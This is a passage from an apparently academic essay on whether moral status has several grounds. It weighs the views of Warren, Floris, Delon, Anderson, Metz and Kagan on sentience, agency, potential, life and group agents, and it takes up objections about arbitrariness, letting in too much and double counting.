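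Callicott worried that a pluralist can pick whichever framework suits her. Suppose deer are stripping a hillside of rare plants. Under a framework for sentient animals, she might have to leave the deer alone, while under one for ecosystems, she might have to shoot some of them. If she has no way to decide between the two, she can choose the one that permits what she already wanted to do. This is a fair criticism of a theory with no ranking, but Warren's theory includes clauses that rank its principles. A single principle does not prevent self-serving choices either, because a farmer who weighs everybody's interests can still exaggerate his own.

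Callicott also objected that moral theories have their own accounts of human nature and the source of value, and that these accounts contradict one another. Someone who applies Kant's theory to people and Bentham's to animals would have to keep changing her mind about why anything matters. This objection is harder to answer, because Warren took her grounds from theories whose defenders each thought their own ground was the only one. Gaut sees this kind of borrowing as an attraction of pluralism, because a pluralist can keep the sound considerations in a rival theory and treat its sole criterion as one among several.

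Whether she can do this depends on the argument she borrows. Bentham cared about animals because they can suffer, and suffering is still bad for a dog if other things matter too. But Kant, on one reading, argued that rational beings have a special worth because everything else gets its value from their choices. If that were true, a dog's pain would not matter in itself, and the pluralist could not list sentience beside agency. She has to reject this argument and find another reason for thinking that agency matters, which Ruth's case might supply.

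Callicott's own theory contains many duties. He traced morality to feelings that evolved among creatures living in communities, and he thought that each of us belongs to several communities at once, from the family to the land we live on. Peter Wenz replied that this makes Callicott a moderate pluralist himself, and that his objections apply only to an extreme pluralism that switches from one whole theory to another. Warren is not an extreme pluralist. She applies all seven of her principles together, instead of using Kantianism for people and utilitarianism for pigs. But she needs reasons for her grounds that can all be true together.

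### How lists of goods get their support

Fletcher's reply to the charge that his list of goods is arbitrary shows at most that hedonists are no better off, not that friendship belongs on the list. Eden Lin, another pluralist about well-being, supports an item more directly, using Robert Nozick's example of a machine that could give people any experiences they liked.

Suppose two women's lives feel exactly the same to them. One has close friends and writes a good book. The other lies in a tank, where a machine connected to her brain makes her believe that she has friends and has written a book. If the first woman's life is better for her, something besides experience must be good for people. Lin thinks this gives us some reason to reject hedonism, though not a conclusive one. A hedonist might reply that the judgment is mistaken, and that we make it because deception usually leads to unhappiness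 in real life. But the hedonist then has to explain away a specific judgment, and the pluralist's argument does not assume that values generally come in lists.

A list of grounds for moral status is harder to support in this way. The two women are ordinary people, and nearly everyone agrees that things can go well or badly for them, so the example only has to vary what they have. Testing whether life or agency is a ground requires a case like a cactus or an agent without feelings. People's judgments about the cactus differ, and many people have no firm judgment about the agent. So the success of lists in the theory of well-being gives little reason to expect the same here.

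The reply from value pluralism stops critics from treating the mere lack of a single basis for moral status as a defect. If moral philosophers had regularly found a single principle behind every list of duties or goods, a theorist who proposed three grounds would have to explain why moral status was an exception. But they have not found a universally accepted principle behind Ross's duties, or agreed on a single good behind Rice's list. Pluralists still cannot say that we should expect several grounds, because Nadia accepts several values but only one ground.

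The reply also does not favour one list over another. Warren could use it to defend her seven principles, but a theorist could use it equally well to defend a list of only sentience and autonomy, or one that added left-handedness. Each theorist would still have to argue for the items separately.

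## Ways to unify a list of grounds

Even if the existence of several values doesn't imply that moral status has several grounds, a pluralist may still find something that unifies her grounds. She needs an account that explains why sentience, for example, confers moral status and left-handedness does not, while still allowing more than one ground.

### A test that every ground must pass

Giacomo Floris gives such an account for a list of two grounds. He uses "moral status" in a narrower sense than mattering for one's own sake. A being has it only if others owe duties to that being in particular, so that it has rights. If Tom slaps Jack, for example, he does something wrong and also wrongs Jack. Floris argues that nobody could owe Jack anything for Jack's own sake unless Jack were valuable in himself. He concludes that a property can be a ground only if it has intrinsic value, which is value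 apart from anything it leads to.

Membership of the human species fails this test, because it is hard to see why having a particular kind of DNA should be valuable in itself. The capacity for moral personality, John Rawls's term for the capacity to have a plan of life and a sense of justice, passes it. Some of Kant's followers value this capacity because a being that has it can choose its own ends and answer for its choices. But infants, many people with severe cognitive disabilities and nonhuman animals lack it, so Floris adds a second ground, the potential to acquire it.

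Many people would like to put species membership on the list, so a test that keeps it off does more than repeat their verdicts. But passing the test is not enough to make a property a ground, so the test can explain why some properties are left off the list but not why others are on it. Floris allows that life may be valuable in itself, yet few people think that bacteria have rights. He says that only some intrinsic values give their bearers rights, but he has no general rule for telling which ones do.

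Floris also doesn't use the test in his case against sentience. He thinks a being's status rises with the degree to which it has the ground. A dolphin or a chimpanzee may be more aware of the world than a newborn baby, so if sentience or consciousness were the ground they shared, the animal's status would be equal to or higher than the baby's. He finds this very hard to accept, and calls the problem the "nonhuman animal superiority objection".

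Tom Regan argued that we can favour humans without ranking them above animals. He imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat with room for only four, and said that the dog should go overboard because death would cost any of the people more. Floris replies that the people should also come first because they are morally superior to the dog. Regan's reason also doesn't apply when the stakes are equal. Singer pointed out that some blow must cause a horse as much pain as a slap causes a baby. If the horse and the baby had the same status, someone who could prevent only the blow or the slap would have to toss a coin. Floris therefore looks for a property that nearly all humans have and animals lack, and the potential for moral personality fits.

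### Whether potential is valuable in itself

Most people agree that potential is valuable for what it leads to, but Floris's test requires more than that. He begins by answering the complaint that potential concerns only what a being might become. A woman who can read has a power even while she is asleep, and a child who cannot read yet but could learn already has the power to acquire that ability.

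He then gives two arguments for thinking that the potential for moral personality is valuable in itself. One is that if certain moral powers are valuable in themselves, the ability to acquire them is too. But suppose a collector prizes a rare orchid for its beauty and keeps some of its seeds. If he learned that nobody would ever plant them, he would have little reason to keep them, although they would still have the power to become orchids. He values that power for the sake of the flowers. Floris needs a reason to think that a child's potential is different.

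His other argument is that the potential is part of the capacity itself. A friendship without duties between the friends would not be a friendship. So if friendship is valuable in itself, he says, the duties that help make it up share in that value. To show that potential is related to capacity in the same way, he borrows an example from Michael Frede, a historian of ancient philosophy. A healthy man is also potentially healthy, because if he fell ill a doctor could cure him. Likewise, part of being a moral person is having the potential to regain one's moral powers after losing them.

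A thing can be necessary to something valuable without being valuable itself. For example, forgiveness may be valuable in itself, and there can be no forgiveness without a wrong, but the wrong is not valuable in itself. Floris could answer that the wrong is only a precondition of forgiveness and not a part of it. He would then have to show that potential is part of the capacity, which seems doubtful. Suppose a woman reasons about justice as well as anyone, but has a rare condition that means she could not regain her moral powers under any circumstances if she lost them. She has the capacity without the potential to regain it. Floris discusses the similar case of people late in life and says that their potential has diminished, since they would still recover in some circumstances. That does not apply to the woman, because she would not recover in any.

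### Lowering the bar

Floris holds that potential has intrinsic value, but he thinks nobody can prove this about any property, since any reason one gives will refer to something else. One can only describe the property, see whether it strikes people as valuable, and then test the resulting theory against cases. He also thinks that the more convinced we are that animals do not outrank infants, the less justification we should require for the claim that potential has value. In his view this doesn't beg the question, because it is an ordinary use of reflective equilibrium, a method Warren also relies on.

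This looks much like adding something to a theory to get the verdict one wants. Someone who was certain that cats outrank dogs could lower the bar in the same way for the capacity to purr. Floris can fairly answer that hardly anyone would stay certain about cats after thinking it over, whereas the judgment about infants is widespread and firm. A firm judgment is evidence, and if infants do outrank dolphins, it is reasonable to believe that something explains why.

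But the judgment supports potential no more than it supports any other property that produces the same ranking. Liao's genetic basis for moral agency produces it in nearly every case, and so does species membership, which Floris rejects. Only the two arguments about intrinsic value favour potential over these other properties. His case most needs those arguments to be strong, but his rule about the bar lets a reader accept them when they are weak.

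On the other hand, Floris accepts implications of his principle that someone who merely wanted to rank humans above animals would avoid. Michael Tooley, who denied that potential matters in itself, imagined a chemical that would turn kittens into adult humans. The usual reply is that an infant's potential comes from within, while the kitten's comes from the chemical. Floris thinks this reply is shaky, since infants also need outside help and the chemical works only because of what kittens are like inside. He accepts that in such a world kittens would have the same right as infants to have their potential fulfilled. He also accepts that a fetus may have a right to life, though he thinks a pregnant woman's right over her own body can outweigh it because an actual moral person has a higher status than a potential one. His second ground therefore has consequences he did not choose for their appeal,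 which makes it less contrived than Warren's line at birth.

It is less clear that the second ground secures the ranking Floris wanted it for. Neither of his grounds applies to any actual animal, so if animals have rights, they must have them through something else, such as sentience. Floris would then need to explain why an infant's potential counts for more than a dolphin's richer awareness. He does say that having a property counts for more than having the potential for it, but this only compares infants with adults.

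### Agency as a second source of welfare

Delon unifies his two grounds, sentience and agency, through welfare. He holds that all and only welfare subjects have moral status, and that a being can be a welfare subject by being either sentient or an agent. On his view, some things are good for an agent because they further its aims, and others because they are ways of exercising agency, such as planning, exploring and playing. If he is right, sentience and agency both confer moral status by making it possible for a life to go well or badly.

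Delon agrees with monists about sentience that moral status protects interests, and that only a welfare subject has interests of the relevant kind. Monists add that things must go well or badly from the subject's own perspective, and that only beings with feelings have a perspective. Delon denies that a being needs feelings for its life to go well or badly.

To make this plausible, he uses David Chalmers's example of Vulcans, conscious beings who think, remember and pursue projects but have no emotions and feel neither pleasure nor pain. Chalmers thinks it would be wrong to kill or imprison them. Suppose a Vulcan botanist has spent thirty years cataloguing mosses, and a vandal burns the catalogue for fun. She feels no distress, but it still seems that something bad has happened to her and that the vandal has wronged her.

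Because Vulcans are conscious, the example counts only against theories that require good or bad feelings. Van der Deijl-Kloeg, who requires only consciousness, can also say that the botanist has moral status. To show that agency is enough by itself, Delon needs an agent with no experience, and people's judgments about such an agent are much less firm. He also leaves open whether the mere possibility of such agents, if none exist, would tell us what moral status depends on.

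Delon's account deals with the selection question better than Floris's test. Under this account, a property belongs on the list if and only if it makes its bearer a welfare subject. Fame does not do this, since a statue can be famous but nothing is good or bad for it. Many philosophers who have never considered agents without feelings also think that moral status depends on welfare, so Delon did not invent the connection to let such agents in.

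A defender of plants will say that moist soil is good for a cactus, and ask why being alive isn't a third source of welfare. Delon assumes that it isn't, without arguing for this in his outline of the view. He could say that a cactus has no aims, only parts that work in certain ways, and some people will find that convincing. But the argument about which properties ground moral status has then become an argument about which properties are sources of welfare, and the defender of plants can ask the same questions about the new list.

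### A separate duty for each ground

Floris cites the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that "the ground of an entitlement determines its nature" and infers that potential and actual moral persons have partly different rights. An adult's capacity to run her own life gives her a claim that others should not interfere. An infant's potential gives it a claim to help in acquiring that capacity, because leaving it alone to make its own decisions would do nothing to develop its potential.

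A pluralist can unify her list of grounds by asking which duties each ground supports. The philosopher James Rachels argued that a characteristic may matter for one kind of treatment but not for another. A mouse's capacity to feel pain is a reason not to burn it, but not a reason to keep its nest private, since a mouse has no notion of privacy.

*Animal rights and the values of nonhuman life* (Anderson 2004) makes the most detailed case for tying different claims to different features. Anderson is moved by concern for animal welfare, belief in animal rights, and environmentalism, but these conflict over what to do. For example, feral pigs are destroying the Hawaiian rainforest. Environmentalists want to hunt them, while defenders of animal rights think this would violate the pigs' right to life. Anderson thinks each side has found something of real value, but none has a principle that does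 justice to all of it.

Anderson mainly objects to an argument that philosophers often use on behalf of animals. On this argument, some humans, such as infants and people with severe dementia, have no greater mental capacities than some animals. These humans have rights, so animals with the same capacities have the same rights. Anderson responds by imagining a parrot and a disabled child who could both learn to speak about as well as a toddler. She thinks the child has a right to lessons, but that it would be absurd to say the parrot does. Parrots live well without human language, while people depend on one another and cannot live a normal human life without it.

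Toddlers also have a right to food and shelter, so if a dolphin's mind is as developed as a toddler's, the argument implies that people must provide for each dolphin too. Anderson denies this even for a pod of dolphins that would starve without help, though she allows that people might feed them out of sympathy or to protect the ecosystem. Everybody can refrain from attacking everybody else without any arrangements, but somebody has to provide food and shelter, and only a society can decide who. So she thinks only members of a society have a right to provision. Pets, farm animals and captive animals qualify, because people have brought them into human society and left them no other way to live.

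In these cases the reason for a right explains its content. Anderson mentions the right of a house-trained pet to wander around the house. Animals that aren't house-trained lack this right because people can't put up with them soiling the carpet, not because they are inferior.

The pet's right also shows that matching properties with duties is not enough to produce a list of grounds. If every property that affects what people owe to a being were a ground, then being house-trained would confer moral status, and so would having a broken leg. But nobody owes a houseplant the run of the house just because it never soils the carpet. A pluralist therefore needs the stricter rule that a ground must support its duty even in a being that has no other ground.

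Most of the features Anderson describes fail this stricter rule. A town can make a statue an honorary citizen, but nobody then owes the statue food. Membership in a society seems to add to the claims of beings that already matter. The child's right to lessons also seems to presuppose that she matters, since it depends on how much worse her life would be without language. A monist about sentience could accept Anderson's verdicts about the parrot, the dolphins and the pet, and say that these features affect only what people owe to beings that can feel.

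Anderson would resist this because she thinks a being's moral considerability depends deeply on the relations it can have with us. Her example is rats that live in people's houses. They have fairly complex minds, but they cannot adjust their behaviour to suit human interests, and people cannot bargain with them. She concludes that people may drive them out and kill them, even painfully if there is no other way. But she also says nobody may torture a rat for fun. That limit holds even when rats and people are in conflict, so it seems to depend on the rat's own capacity to suffer.

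Sentience satisfies the rule, and so does autonomy if Mogensen is right about beings that govern themselves without feeling anything. Anderson also believes that living things and ecosystems have value in their own right, but her cases don't include a wrong done to a plant.

### One relationship and many degrees

Metz (2011), in *An African Theory of Moral Status*, sets three conditions for a good theory. Humans and animals should both have moral status, humans should have more of it, and both should have it for the same reason. He thinks Kantian theories fail the first condition by leaving out animals, and utilitarianism fails the second by giving many animals the same status as humans. Warren's theory fails the third because she gives several reasons for moral status.

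Metz's theory draws on a strand of sub-Saharan ethics that he connects with the maxim "A person is a person through other persons". As he understands it, people live in community when they think of themselves as "we", pursue shared ends and help one another for the other's sake. English speakers might call this friendship, or love in a broad sense. According to Metz, the more capable a being is of such a relationship with normal human beings, the higher its moral status. A being that could both give and receive this kind of treatment has full status, while one that could only receive it has partial status.

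Other relational theories require an actual relationship, which leaves out hermits and prisoners in solitary confinement. Metz avoids this by asking only what a being's nature makes possible, so people do not lose their status when they are asleep, drunk or alone. Chimpanzees and gorillas come highest among the animals, because they can cooperate and show sympathy to some extent. Most other warm-blooded animals come next, then fish. Metz thinks trees have no moral status, because they cannot live better or worse lives in the sense that care for them would require. Small differences do not affect status, so even if people could bond slightly more easily with dogs than with cats, the two would belong in what he calls the same orbit.

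Metz can therefore explain much of what Warren needed several principles to cover. On his account, a person with a severe cognitive disability has higher moral status than an animal with the same abilities, because normal humans can more readily identify with her and care for her. A newborn has higher status than a late fetus, even if they have the same intrinsic properties, because people can look the newborn in the eye, feed it and comfort it. This gives Metz a reason why birth matters to moral status, which Warren had trouble finding.

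However, Metz's theory seems to explain the simplest cases backwards. Kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog. On his theory, the dog matters because people could sympathise with it and help it, but they can do this only because the dog can suffer or do well. Metz himself says that a rock cannot be an object of care because it cannot have a better or worse life. So the dog's welfare and human dispositions together seem to explain why the dog matters.

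Those dispositions are an odd basis for a ranking. Fish rank low partly because people are less disposed to feel for them. If people's nature changed and they felt for fish as they do for puppies, fish would rise in moral status without changing themselves. Something similar happens to McMahan's ordinary chimpanzees when enhanced ones outnumber them. Metz says he has not yet had space to answer some objections, including whether cute animals outrank ugly ones.

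Metz considers grounding moral status in the potential for communal relationships, but chooses the capacity for them "precisely because of my prior stance on the abortion debate". He believes that early abortion is permissible and infanticide is wrong, and suggests that readers who think the two equally wrong should probably develop a theory based on potential. Floris chose potential because it gives infants the rank he thinks they deserve. So theorists can tailor a single ground to the verdict they want as easily as a list.

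### When the unifier does the explaining

Critics can pose a dilemma for any pluralist who claims to have unified her list of grounds. If the unifying account explains why the grounds confer moral status, the property it names seems to be the real ground, and the items on the list are only ways of having that property. The theory has then become a form of monism. If the account does not explain this, the grounds still lack a common explanation, and the theory is no more unified than before.

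Metz grounds moral status in the capacity for communal relationships. He presents his theory as a form of monism and regards this as an advantage. A pluralist could use his ground to unify sentience and agency by saying that sentience lets a being receive care and agency lets it give care. But she would then have to give up pluralism, because the capacity for communal relationships would confer status in both cases.

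Delon's theory also becomes monist, though he might dispute this. He could say that sentience and agency are the grounds, and that they confer status by making a being a welfare subject. Similarly, we say that a sailor died by drowning, even though drowning and strangling both kill by depriving the brain of oxygen. On either description, one basic claim about welfare supports everything on Delon's list, so the list is not ad hoc. However, this limits him to reasons that have to do with welfare, and Ruth's complaint against her son does not seem to rest on her welfare.

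Floris treats intrinsic value as necessary but not sufficient for conferring rights. If it were sufficient, his theory would have a single ground, but bacteria might well have rights. Because it is not sufficient, it does not explain why the capacity and the potential for moral personality confer rights when other valuable properties do not. He is left with two grounds and a separate argument for each.

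Matching each ground with its own duties escapes the dilemma if the pluralist adopts the stricter rule. Suppose a hospital admits one patient with a broken hip, another with pneumonia and a third in labour. All three need hospital care, but "needing hospital care" is not a further condition that explains why they need it. The first needs surgery because her hip is broken, and the second needs oxygen because her lungs are failing. The hospital's list of reasons for admission still isn't arbitrary, because a doctor can explain why it includes pneumonia and leaves out hay fever by saying what a hospital would do for each.

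A pluralist can say something similar about sentience and autonomy. Her general rule is that a ground is a property that gives its bearer a claim to some kind of treatment, whatever else the bearer is like. This rule adds little to the definition of moral status, so it does not introduce a deeper property that could replace the grounds. Being able to suffer explains why a baby has a claim not to be hurt, and being competent to decide explains why Ruth had a claim not to be overruled. The rule also lets the pluralist reject candidates such as fame and left-handedness, since neither gives a being a claim to anything by itself.

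Anderson calls her general approach a "rational attitude theory of value". On theories of this kind, a thing is valuable if it is rational to take a favourable attitude towards it, and different attitudes suit different things. Sympathy suits an animal in pain, respect suits a person's decision, and wonder may suit a rainforest. The theory covers all three without supposing that the animal, the person and the rainforest share a feature that makes them valuable.

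A critic may reply that the pluralist's rule does not show which properties give rise to claims. This is true, so the rule cannot settle whether being alive belongs on the list. Under the rule, the answer depends on whether a cactus has a claim against someone who uproots it for no reason, and a defender of plants still has to argue that it does.

Unifying a list in this way also has a drawback for pluralists. If each ground brings its own duties, a being with several grounds has more kinds of claim than a being with one, but we can't infer which of them ranks higher. The horse and the baby each have a claim not to be hurt because they can feel pain. If the two blows hurt equally, the claims seem equally strong. Anyone who thinks we should protect the baby first has to find the reason elsewhere, perhaps in the trust its parents have placed in us, or in what the blow might do to it later in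 life.

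## Whether a longer list lets in too much

A pluralist who is unsure whether we can wrong a cactus may be tempted to add life to her list of grounds for moral status, to be safe. Critics think this is how pluralists end up attributing moral status to things that plainly lack it.

### What adding a ground does

Suppose a theorist holds that sentience and agency are each sufficient for moral status. The beings with moral status are then those that are sentient, agents, or both. If she adds life to the list, all living things have moral status too, and every being that had it before still does.

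Adding a criterion may not enlarge the set of things with moral status. Someone who starts with life and then adds sentience lets in nothing new, unless something that isn't alive can feel. Most of Warren's seven principles also let in nothing new, because the beings they cover already have moral status as living things. Leaving organisations aside, only principle 5, on ecological importance, and principle 7, on other people's attributions of moral status, can bring in things that are not alive.

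The length of a list is a poor guide to how much it lets in. Schweitzer's list has one item, life, and includes every bacterium, while a two-item list of sentience and agency includes none. But adding another sufficient ground cannot fix a list that lets in too much. A theorist has to drop or narrow the ground responsible, or limit what moral status entitles its bearers to. Warren mostly does the last of these, through her ranking clauses.

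### A bacterium, a river, a parrot and a statue

Principle 1 gives a bacterium moral status because it is alive. People may still kill it for a good reason that does not violate the other six principles, and washing one's hands violates none of them. But Warren admits, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Respect for Life Principle* (2008), that Principle 1 does not explain which reasons are good enough.

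Disease is an easy case for Warren. A harder case is a bored technician who pours bleach into a dish of harmless bacteria just to watch the colour change. The blog post imagines a hiker who has plenty of food but traps and kills birds for fun. Most people would agree that the hiker wrongs the birds, but few would say that the technician wrongs the bacteria. The ranking clause doesn't help Warren here, because sparing the bacteria would not violate anyone's rights. She could say that idle curiosity is a good enough reason to kill them, but then it is hard to see what their moral status amounts to.

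The clause does help when the numbers are large. A course of antibiotics can kill a trillion bacteria. If each had a claim a billionth as strong as the patient's, and claims added up, the bacteria's combined claim would be a thousand times as strong as the patient's. Warren avoids this result because an agent's right to life is not subject to principle 1, however many organisms are killed to protect it.

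A river habitat is not alive, but principle 5 allows people to give it moral status. According to the blog essay *Warren's Multi-criterial theory of moral status*, Warren concedes that lifeless things cannot be harmed as living things can, and that duties concerning them need not be duties to them. She would still let people regard a river as having moral status, because they might then protect it better. This gives people a reason to act as if the river mattered for its own sake, but it does not show that the river does. Lovering raised a similar objection to Warren's practical argument about infants, and it seems stronger here because a river, unlike an infant, cannot feel.

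The ranking clause limits what people may do for the river. Suppose wardens want to poison introduced trout that are eating the native frogs. If trout can feel, principle 2 requires the wardens to show that no gentler method would work.

The essay's author has a parrot, Pierre, who is alive and sentient. Pierre therefore has moral status without principle 6, which only raises it above that of the wild birds outside. Principle 6 ranks below principle 5, so if a pet cat hunts a bird that is important to its ecosystem, the owner should put the bird first and keep the cat indoors. In other cases the ranking gives no guidance. The author's aunt spent $20,000 on chemotherapy for a cat, which died anyway, and the author would rather have given the money to people in danger abroad. Whether principle 6 permits the aunt's choice depends on whether those people have a right to her help. A right to life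 might include a right to be helped, or it might only forbid killing them.

In 2001 the Taliban dynamited two giant statues of the Buddha at Bamiyan, Afghanistan. The statues were neither alive nor ecologically important, so only principle 7 could have given them moral status. Warren says that people should give a fair hearing to one another's reasons for attributing moral status, but may reject attributions that are irrational, cruel or incompatible with others' rights. The essay objects that she doesn't explain how to settle conflicts, since the Taliban regarded the statues as idols. It suggests that covering them might have respected both views.

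Principle 7 could let in almost anything, because people can revere a teapot as sincerely as a statue. This matters less if Wetlesen is right that the principle only restates the respect people owe one another. On that reading, the Taliban wronged the people who revered the statues, but principle 7 gives the statues themselves no moral status. Warren's practical argument does not give a river moral status either. The bacterium is a real test of her theory, because she does think that killing it needlessly wrongs it.

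### Where the ranking comes from

Warren has some independent support for ranking people above microbes, since she argues that a society that treated their deaths alike could not survive. But this argument does not explain why she ranks ecological importance above membership in a household. Society would also survive if she swapped principles 5 and 6, though the cat might then be allowed to go on hunting.

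Lovering doubts that Warren's ranking reflects the beings' properties. He points out that she rejects rival theories because their consequences are "pragmatically unacceptable", and that she seems convinced from the start that normal adults, and the infants they care about, should have full moral status. He concludes that she puts practical considerations first. If he is right, agents may rank highest only because they find this convenient. Warren can fairly reply that a duty nobody could live by is probably not a duty, but this supports only the broad outline of her ranking.

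He also reports Jeff McMahan's worry about the ceiling on moral status. If a being's worth rises with its capacities up to a threshold, why should it stop rising there? The threshold looks like an ad hoc stipulation designed to save our belief in human equality.

Wetlesen gives a fuller justification for his ranking. He thinks every organism has a kind of self-determination, since it organises and maintains itself, while moral agents determine their conduct by reasons. The more closely an organism's self-determination resembles a moral agent's, the higher its moral status and the stronger our duties to it. Apes therefore rank high, and bacteria rank very low but above zero.

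He also argues for treating all agents as equals. If people discussed what moral status each of them should have, anyone whom the others proposed to rank lower could object, so no ranking could win everybody's agreement. Since any other agent could join the discussion, the argument covers all agents. Bacteria cannot take part, so they cannot object to being ranked lower. This is a better reason for a ceiling than a wish to save equality, at least for people who accept that valid moral rules depend on agreement. It is less clear why a bacterium's claim should depend on how much it resembles us.

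His reason for giving the bacterium any status draws on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea that our reasons come from our sense of who we are. If I regard my own striving to stay alive as part of who I am, and I see the same striving in other organisms, I have a reason to respect it there too. But by the same argument, a woman who regards being left-handed as part of who she is would have a reason to favour left-handed chimpanzees over right-handed ones. He needs a further reason why striving is the right thing to identify with.

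### The odds of a mistake

A critic might still object that a longer list is more likely to include a spurious ground. Suppose, for illustration, that each ground has an independent 10 per cent chance of being spurious. The chance that at least one is spurious is then 19 per cent for a list of two grounds (1 − 0.9²) and about 52 per cent for a list of seven (1 − 0.9⁷).

A monist runs a risk too, because choosing one of seven candidates means rejecting the other six. If each of these has an independent 10 per cent chance of being genuine, the chance that she has left out a real ground is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. If the ground she chose also has a 10 per cent chance of being spurious, her chance of making at least one mistake is 52 per cent, the same as for the pluralist with seven grounds.

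The two figures match because each theorist has given seven verdicts, and we have assumed that each verdict is 90 per cent reliable, whether it is a "yes" or a "no". The same six candidates cannot each be 90 per cent likely to be genuine and 90 per cent likely to be spurious, so the two theorists must read the evidence differently. The figures are no reason to prefer a short list, and anyone choosing between the theories has to go back to the evidence for each candidate.

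The calculation for seven grounds also exaggerates the risk of letting in too much. Principles 5 and 6 both rest on membership in a community, so they may well be either both genuine or both spurious, which lowers the chance of at least one error. And a spurious ground lets in nothing new if a genuine ground covers the same beings. If being a pet were irrelevant, Pierre would still have moral status because he can feel. On Warren's list, it is mainly the principles based on life, ecological importance and other people's attributions that could let in things the others leave out. If each of these three has a 10 per cent chance of being spurious, the chance that at least one is spurious is about 27 per cent.

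Some mistakes about moral status also do more harm than others. If bacteria have no moral status, people who give them a little may waste some effort on sparing them, but if dogs have moral status, people who deny it may torture them without a qualm. Wrongly including something does serious harm only when its claims are strong enough to compete with those of other beings. Warren's clauses prevent this for bacteria but not for moral agents.

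### Corporations as agents

In *Group agents and moral status*, Lovett and Riedener use organisations to test theories of moral status. They assume, as many philosophers now do, that a company or university can be an agent in its own right, with beliefs, desires and intentions that fit together. If agency is a sufficient ground, organisations have moral status. If they are also moral agents, Warren's principle 3 gives them full and equal rights to life and liberty. Nothing limits that principle, so the court that broke up Standard Oil would have violated the company's right to life.

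Organisations seem to have some claims on us but not others. A lecturer who promises the University of Oxford a new graduate programme, and then goes on holiday instead, seems to wrong the university. A man who had a happy childhood in an orphanage seems to owe it gratitude. But Goldman Sachs has no claim to a vote. A theory based only on agency seems to give organisations all these claims, including the vote. A theory based only on welfare gives them all or none, depending on whether organisations have welfare.

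A pluralist might say that welfare grounds the rights to life and to vote, while agency grounds claims to gratitude and to having promises kept. Lovett and Riedener reply that this "seems ad hoc", because dissolving an organisation damages its agency at least as much as breaking a promise to it does. Their reply is also a problem for a pluralist who assigns a separate duty to each ground. If autonomy gives Ruth a claim not to be overruled, the pluralist has to explain why a court may overrule a company.

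Their own answer is that organisations have no moral status, and that our apparent duties to them rest on the interests of their members. People have an interest in doing things well together, and breaking a promise to a university makes that harder for everyone who works there. The duty remains after the person who accepted the promise leaves, so it is not owed simply to that person. Rockefeller had an interest in keeping Standard Oil together, but the interests of consumers and competitors outweighed it. *The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that only individual humans can have rights and duties, even if the best social science treats organisations as persons.

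Appealing to members' interests explains why a company seems to have claims, but it does not remove agency from anyone's list. Lovett and Riedener can deny moral status to companies because they tie claims to welfare and think welfare requires consciousness. Mogensen cannot use that argument, since he does not make respect for autonomy depend on welfare. He could say that a company does not govern itself by its own values, because its members can vote to change its aims. But people's values also depend on things outside their control, such as their upbringing, so he would have to explain why companies are different.

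### When an odd verdict is a correction

Anyone who says that a theory lets in too much must be confident that the extra beings lack moral status. Wetlesen is less confident, noting that people generally accepted slavery until about 150 years before he wrote, and that Jains and Buddhists have for millennia rejected the view that only moral persons count. He thinks opinion may be moving towards granting moral status to all living things, though this could take centuries.

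The comparison with slavery is weaker than it looks. Enslaved people could and did object to their exclusion, so by his own argument about agreement it was never valid, whereas bacteria cannot object. Opinion has also moved the other way, since many people stopped revering springs and trees once they no longer believed spirits lived in them. A theorist who expects opinion to shift in her favour therefore needs a reason why it should.

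The experiments with morphine gave people who already believed that pain matters a reason to count fish, since they provided some evidence that fish can feel it. No similar discovery seems likely to settle whether bacteria matter for their own sake, because a microbiologist who knows exactly how they feed, move and divide can still doubt that they do. A pluralist who shares that doubt can drop life from her list and keep sentience and agency, whereas Schweitzer could not have dropped life without giving up his whole theory.

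## Whether several grounds count the same thing twice

Critics suspect pluralists of counting the same thing twice. Even if every ground on a list is genuine, a theorist might credit a being once for its capacity to feel and again for another property that consists largely in that capacity. The being would then seem to matter more than it does, just as a household would look poorer than it is if an accountant entered the same gas bill under both "heating" and "utilities".

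Double counting can occur only if meeting a further ground adds to a being's moral status. Suppose a country grants citizenship to anyone born there and to anyone with a citizen for a parent. A woman who meets both conditions has one citizenship and one vote. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because each condition would have been enough without the other. Nothing is counted twice, because the conditions are not added together. If moral status is all or nothing, a theory on which either life or sentience is enough for it works the same way. A dog qualifies on both grounds and a daffodil on only one, but the dog does not have more moral status as a result. It may have more claims on us, such as a claim not to be hurt, but only because it can be hurt.

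The charge of double counting applies only to theories on which a being matters more if it has more grounds for moral status, or has one of them to a greater degree.

### Kagan's multiplier

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan defends a pluralist view of grounds, on which sentience and agency are each enough for a being to matter for its own sake. He calls mattering in this way "standing" and uses "status" for how much, and in what ways, a being matters. Ouyang (2024) explains in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* that on Kagan's view the two grounds matter for different reasons. A being that can feel pleasure and pain has a welfare that can rise or fall, while an agent has a will that merits respect.

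Kagan argues against what he calls unitarians, who think every being that matters at all matters equally. Unitarians can still save a drowning person before a drowning mouse, because the person normally has more to lose. But they value a unit of welfare the same whoever gets it, whereas Kagan values it less if it goes to a being with a lower degree of status. According to Jeff Sebo's review *How to Count Animals, more or less*, one of Kagan's formulas multiplies a being's level of welfare by its degree of status. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* (2018), Kagan illustrates these degrees with numbers like 1, 0.9 and 0.8. He expects people to need only about half a dozen levels in practice, because they would make too many mistakes sorting animals into more.

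A being's moral status rises with its capacity for welfare and its capacity for agency. It also rises somewhat if the being could develop such capacities later, as a baby can, or could have had them now if not for an accident.

Suppose a charity can spend its last grant on a woman, who would gain 10 units of welfare, or on a dog, who would gain 2. A unitarian favours the woman by 5 to 1. Suppose also that she would gain more because her greater mental capacities let her look forward to the benefit and share it with friends. If the same capacities give her a degree of status of 1 and the dog a degree of 0.2, her gain is worth 10 × 1 = 10 and the dog's 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, a ratio of 25 to 1. In general, if the gain and the weight are both proportional to a being's capacities c, the value of the gain is proportional to c². The gain of a being with a hundredth of the woman's capacities would count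 for one ten-thousandth as much as hers.

Using a quantity twice is sometimes correct. A square room five metres wide needs 25 times as many tiles as a square room one metre wide, because its floor is both five times as long and five times as wide. So critics have to show that the woman's mental capacities give the charity only one reason to favour her, and that Kagan has counted that reason twice.

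### Whether there is a second reason

Schukraft (2020), in *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, adopts the multiplier as a common currency for deciding how to divide resources among animals. He multiplies a quantity of welfare by a number between 0 and 1 and calls the result "status-adjusted welfare". For unitarians the number is always 1.

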